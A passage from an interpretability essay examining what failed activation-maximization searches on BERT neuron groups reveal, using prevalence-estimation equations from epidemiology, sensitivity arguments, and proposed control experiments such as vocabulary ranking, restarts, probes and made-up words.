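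By the same calculation, the 25 targets outside the closest 20 averaged at least 0.05. With groups of ten neurons, where nearly every search failed, the average was only about 0.01. So even the worst failures with 250 neurons seem to have leaned slightly towards their targets. Larger groups might simply lean towards words in general. Comparing each failed vector's cosine with its own target to its cosines with the other 99 targets would test this. Baeumel and colleagues made their data and code public, so the comparison may not need new searches.

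### One equation with three unknowns

Let $\pi$ be the share of groups that encode their word and $s$ the sensitivity of the search. Let $f$ be the false recovery rate, the chance that the search returns the target although the group does not encode it. The share of words recovered is then

$$r = \pi s + (1-\pi)f$$

Epidemiologists use the same equation to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect test. Lewis and Torgerson (2012), in *A tutorial in estimating the prevalence of disease in humans and animals*, point out that the equation has three unknowns, but the data provide only one number. For BERT, this number is $r = 0.67$.

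Suppose first that $f$ is close to zero, since a search will hardly ever hit the target by luck. Each value of $\pi$ then implies a sensitivity of $0.67/\pi$, and the chance that a failed group lacks its word is $(1-\pi)/0.33$:

| Groups that encode their word | Sensitivity | Chance that a failed group lacks its word |
|---|---|---|
| 67% | 100% | 100% |
| 80% | 84% | 61% |
| 90% | 74% | 30% |
| 100% | 67% | 0% |

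All four rows fit the result equally well. The first row is the conjecture, which is true only if the search never misses a word that the neurons encode.

Searches on GPT-2 provide a case similar to the last row. With their baseline settings, Słowikowski and Majewski recovered 66.9% of ten-token texts from the model's activations, although every text was recoverable in principle. Increasing only the number of search steps, from 250 to 2,000, raised the rate from about 14% to 84%. When tested on 100 of these texts, Nikolaou and colleagues' search method recovered all of them. Matching a recorded pattern is a different task from maximizing an average, so we cannot infer the sensitivity in BERT from these rates. But they show that a search can miss a third or even most of its targets when none are absent.

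Which row is most plausible depends on what "encode" means. If it means that the word is decodable when BERT processes it on its own, $\pi$ is probably close to 100%, because two words are unlikely to produce exactly the same 250 activations. (Nikolaou and colleagues made billions of comparisons between texts in six other models and never found two texts with the same final vector, although they compared complete vectors.) The conjecture is then probably false for nearly all of the 33 groups. If "encode" means that the group is selective for the word, $\pi$ could be much lower. A recovery rate provides no direct evidence about causal use, because the search never changes what the model does with the word.

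Whether $f$ can be assumed to be close to zero also depends on what "encode" means. Luck alone would produce few false recoveries. But if "encode" means that BERT *learned* to represent the word in these neurons, the circular choice of neurons could produce many, as it does in a network with random weights. If it means selectivity, false recoveries are also possible, because the word closest to the optimized vector may not be the one that excites the group most.

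Solving the equation for $\pi$ shows how much this matters:

$$\pi = \frac{r-f}{s-f}$$

With a sensitivity of 90% and no false recoveries, 74% of the groups would encode their words. If the false recovery rate were 30%, this would fall to 62%, and 17% of the groups with successful recoveries would not encode their words. *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification*, which derives this formula for medical data, notes that it breaks down when $s$ equals $f$. The test is then as likely to be positive for healthy people as for sick ones, so its results give no information about how many are sick.

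### The same words with 200 more neurons

One comparison within the BERT experiment shows that some failures did not mean information about the word was absent, in at least one sense. Under the relative rule, Baeumel and colleagues ranked all neurons for each word and took the top 250 or the top 450, so the larger group contains the smaller one. Anyone who can decode the word from the 250 activations can also decode it from the 450 by ignoring the other 200. If failures reflected only whether a word was decodable, recovery could therefore never fall when the group grew.

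The number of targets among the 20 words closest to the optimized vector fell from 75 with 250 neurons to 68 with 450. The search therefore found at least seven words with 250 neurons that it missed with 450, and the number could be higher if it found others only with 450. For each of these words, the group of 450 contains 250 neurons from which the search had already found the word, so at least seven of the 32 failures with 450 neurons were not absence in the decodable sense. The chance that a failed group of 450 lacks its word is thus at most 25 in 32, or 78%, and the sensitivity is at most 68 in 75, or 91%.

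The argument assumes that both sets of groups come from the same rankings of the same 100 words, as Baeumel and colleagues describe. It also assumes that a word is decodable from a group if the search recovers it, since the search is unlikely to recover a word by luck. This second assumption is hardly needed for words on their own, because they could be decoded from almost any group of this size, but nobody has checked it for words in sentences.

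The claim is about these 100 words rather than words in general, so sampling error does not weaken the argument. The argument also holds if the seven words dropped out only because the second search began from a different random start, since the failure would then be due to the starting point and not the neurons.

However, if a group is selective for a word, a larger group that contains it may not be. The average response to the target falls from 0.771 with 250 neurons to 0.694 with 450, so the average response of the 200 added neurons must be about 0.60. Suppose that another word produces an average of 0.70 in the first 250 neurons and 0.75 in the added 200. The target's average is higher than the other word's in the smaller group (0.77 to 0.70) but lower in the larger one (0.69 to 0.72). The larger group would not be selective for the target, and a search that missed it would be working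 correctly. In the four-neuron example, adding neurons had the opposite effect and made the group selective for the target. We therefore can't tell from the fall in recovery whether the seven larger groups are selective.

The argument also doesn't apply directly to the groups of 250 neurons, which the conjecture is about. Recovery rose when the groups grew from 100 to 250 neurons, so that change doesn't imply that the search missed any decodable words. But the search was the same for 250 neurons as for 450, and if it misses decodable words with 450, it would be surprising if it never did so with 250.

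### How much a failure should change our minds

A failed search is evidence of absence whenever the search is more likely to succeed with an encoded word than without one. But the evidence can be anything from nearly conclusive to almost worthless. Suppose that, before the search, a group is as likely to encode its word as not, and that false recoveries never happen. After a failure, the chance that the word is absent is

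$$P(\text{absent}\mid\text{failure}) = \frac{0.5}{0.5 + 0.5(1-s)} = \frac{1}{2-s}$$

If a method has a sensitivity of 95%, a failed recovery raises the chance that the word is absent from 50% to 95%. One method found a planted one-token password 5.1% of the time. At that sensitivity, a failure raises the chance only to 51%.

Medical researchers have long dealt with the same problem. *Absence of evidence is not evidence of absence* (Altman and Bland, 1995) discusses a trial that compared two treatments for bleeding veins in 100 patients, although the researchers had calculated that they needed 1,800. The trial had only a 5% chance of detecting the difference they considered worthwhile. They found no significant difference and concluded that the treatments were equally effective, but their data were compatible with cure rates up to 20 percentage points apart. In another case, 19 of 24 trials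 of drugs that dissolve blood clots had no significant result, but the 24 trials together showed that the drugs reduced deaths after a heart attack by 22%.

Neither of the two example sensitivities applies to BERT. If $f$ is close to zero, the sensitivity and the share of groups that encode their words must each be at least about 67%, because multiplying them gives the share of words the search recovered. A starting probability of 50% is therefore too low. With only 100 words, both 67% figures could be off by several points. A sensitivity of 5.1% would imply that the number of groups encoding their words is 13 times the total number of groups. Lewis and Torgerson explain that when a calculation like this gives an impossible share, the assumed accuracy must be wrong for the population under study.

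They also stress that a test's accuracy changes with the population. For example, with the same fast settings, Słowikowski and Majewski's search recovered 35% of ten-token texts from a general web collection but only 10% of those from Wikipedia. Sensitivity can also vary within a set of words. If the search in BERT also has trouble with common function words, a failure for "of" is weaker evidence of absence than a failure for "hilltop". Suppose 80% of groups encode their word, regardless of which word it is. If sensitivity is 95% for words like "hilltop", a group that fails has an 83% probability of lacking its word. If sensitivity is 50% for function words, that probability is only 33%.

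### Ranking the words without a search

The first step after a failure is to rank the whole vocabulary by the group's mean activation and check the target's rank. This takes almost no computation.

If another word ranks first, the group is not selective for its target, so the conjecture is right about this group in the selective sense, whatever the search returned. The target's exact rank still matters, because second place behind "hilltops" would mean something different from 5,000th place behind unrelated words.

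If the target ranks first but the search missed it, the conjecture is wrong about this group, at least for words given to BERT on their own. Either the search stopped at a lower peak, or it found a vector that excites the neurons more than any word does, which would mean the group's maximum does not lie at a word. The second seems more likely in BERT, because the optimized vectors excited the groups of 250 neurons, on average, almost twice as strongly as the targets did.

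The ranking can cover all 100 groups, not just the failures, so it would also give a direct estimate of $\pi$ for selectivity. Comparing the ranking with the search results would then show the sensitivity and the false recovery rate for selectivity. Measuring selectivity within sentences would need a separate count on ordinary text.

### Starting at the target and starting again

A team in the 2023 trojan competition proposed starting the search at the known answer. In BERT, this would probably require smaller steps than the original search took, because a single word's embedding is a much shorter vector than the random mixture that search started from. Steps of the original size could immediately move the search away from a nearby maximum.

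If the search stays closest to "hilltop", there is a peak near the word. If this peak is higher than the original result, the first search failed to find the maximum, and we can learn little about the neurons from its result. If it is lower, the first search found something that the group responds to more strongly. If the search drifts away from "hilltop", a better starting point would not have helped. This still wouldn't show that the word is absent, since many of the competition's planted triggers were not at a peak either.

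Repeating the search from several random starts can help decide between the four rows of the earlier table. If every group that encodes its word has the same chance of success in each search, and the searches are independent, five searches per group would recover about 67 words at least once in the first row, 80 in the second, 90 in the third and nearly 100 in the last. Any clear rise above 67 would be evidence that some groups encode their words even though the original search failed to recover them.

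The researcher can also learn from where the searches end. If they all reach the same vector, it is probably the true maximum, and the word is not there. If they reach many different vectors with similar activations, the group has many peaks, and the word closest to any one of them means little.

With the same assumptions, it is possible to calculate how many searches must fail before absence is a safe conclusion. *Detectability and impact of repetitive surveys on threatened West African crocodylians* uses this formula for the number of visits to a site:

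$$N = \frac{\log(1-C)}{\log(1-p)}$$

Here $p$ is the chance of detecting the animal on one visit if it is there, and $C$ is the desired chance of detecting it at least once. For $C = 95\%$, a search with 67% sensitivity would need three attempts, and one with 5.1% sensitivity would need 58.

The weak point is the assumption that all groups are equally easy to recover. In *Addressing widespread detection heterogeneity in avian occupancy modeling using passive acoustic surveys*, Rhinehart, Czarnecki and colleagues (2026) show what happens to bird surveys when the equivalent assumption is false. They compare a landscape where birds live at 50% of the sites, and each visit to those sites has an 80% chance of detecting them, with one where birds live at 80% of the sites, but the chance of detection at most of those sites is close to either 0% or 100%. After two visits per site, the two landscapes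 produce almost the same data, and a standard model estimates that birds live at 50% of the sites in the first and 52% in the second. After ten visits, the data are visibly different, but the model's estimate for the second landscape is still only 64%.

Neuron groups may be like the second landscape. If the search finds some words almost every time and others almost never, repeating it will add few recoveries even when every group encodes its word. More recoveries would therefore count against the conjecture, but an unchanged number would not prove it. Restarting also doesn't always help a search escape local optima. Graham and colleagues report that Evolutionary Prompt Optimization often gets stuck despite restarting at regular intervals.

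### Looking for the missing information

If the target word ranks low and repeated searches don't find it, it may still be decodable. Matching the activations that the word produces is one way to check, and it also makes a failed search easy to recognize. In the GPT-2 experiments, the total error for correctly recovered texts was about ten orders of magnitude smaller than for texts with a mistake, so Słowikowski and Majewski could detect failures without knowing the original text.

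That experiment used complete vectors, though. A group of 250 activations cannot determine all 768 coordinates of an embedding, so many different vectors may reproduce the pattern exactly. A search that is not restricted to real words could reach zero error far from "hilltop", and this would not mean that the group lacks the word. Comparing the pattern with the recorded patterns of all real words avoids this problem, but almost any group would pass that test.

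A probe on full sentences is a more demanding test. If it detects "hilltop" reliably, the group does carry information about the word, even though the search failed. If it also does better than the control probe on random neurons, the group has some special connection to the word. If several kinds of probe fail on the group but succeed on the whole layer, their failure is much stronger evidence that the information is absent than a failed search is.

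Maximization can't show some connections between neurons and a word. Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and colleagues (2026) studied neurons in image networks that encode the *absence* of a concept, so that adding the concept to an input lowers their activation (*What is Missing?*). A neuron can encode an absence this way if it has a positive connection to one concept and a negative connection to another. They built a small network by hand whose output responds to movement to the right and is suppressed by movement to the left. The inputs with the highest activation did not reveal this suppression, but searching for the input with the *lowest* activation did.

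A neuron in a BERT group might be active for "hilltop" partly because plural nouns suppress it and "hilltop" is singular. The input that maximizes a group of such neurons would point away from plural nouns and might be far from "hilltop". A researcher could also minimize the group's mean activation and look at the words closest to the resulting input. If these were mostly plural nouns, the group would contain information about the target even though maximization didn't recover it.

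### Groups with a known answer

All these checks examine one failed group at a time. To learn the method's error rates, a researcher has to run it on groups whose answer is known.

If groups of 250 randomly chosen neurons lead to the same symbols and random words as the failed groups, those results come from the method rather than the neurons. Groups chosen for a different word are a stricter comparison. If a search on the neurons for "violin" often returns "hilltop", recovering "hilltop" from its own group is weak evidence of a special connection between that group and the word. The two words' groups may share many neurons, so it would help to report the overlap.

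Neither comparison shows how often the circular choice of neurons produces a success by itself. To measure this, a researcher could test made-up words. For each one, they would feed BERT a random vector of the same length as a typical embedding, choose the 250 neurons by the usual rule, add the vector to the list of possible answers, and run the search. Every recovery would be false, because BERT can't have learned the word. If the search recovered 60% of the made-up words, the 67% for real words would be poor evidence of learning. This test would slightly understate the evidence of learning, because a random vector has fewer close neighbors than a real word and is easier to recover. Placing the made-up vectors among the real embeddings would make the comparison fairer.

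To measure sensitivity, the researcher needs groups that are known to encode their word, such as groups in networks with hand-set weights. If the search recovers 59 words out of 59, its sensitivity is above 95% with 95% confidence, because a search with exactly 95% sensitivity would recover all 59 with a probability of only $0.95^{59} \approx 4.8\%$. With one miss, the same conclusion would require 93 groups. If the search recovered only 40 of the 59, its sensitivity would be about 68%, and a result like the one in BERT could occur even if every group encoded its word.

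The known groups should resemble the BERT groups in size, in overlap and in how nonlinear their layers are. Otherwise, a high sensitivity measured on the known groups may not hold for the BERT groups.

Lewis and Torgerson describe how to estimate tests' error rates without known answers, by applying three different tests to the same cases. There are eight possible patterns of results, and because the total number of cases is fixed, seven of the eight counts are independent. That is enough to estimate seven unknowns: the share of true cases, plus the sensitivity and false positive rate of each test. But the tests must make their errors independently. Three searches that maximize the same average would tend to fail on the same groups, and the calculation would count these shared failures as absences. A probe makes different errors, but it tests whether a word is decodable, while the ranking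 tests whether the group is selective for it. Combining them would mix two meanings of "encoded" in a single estimate.
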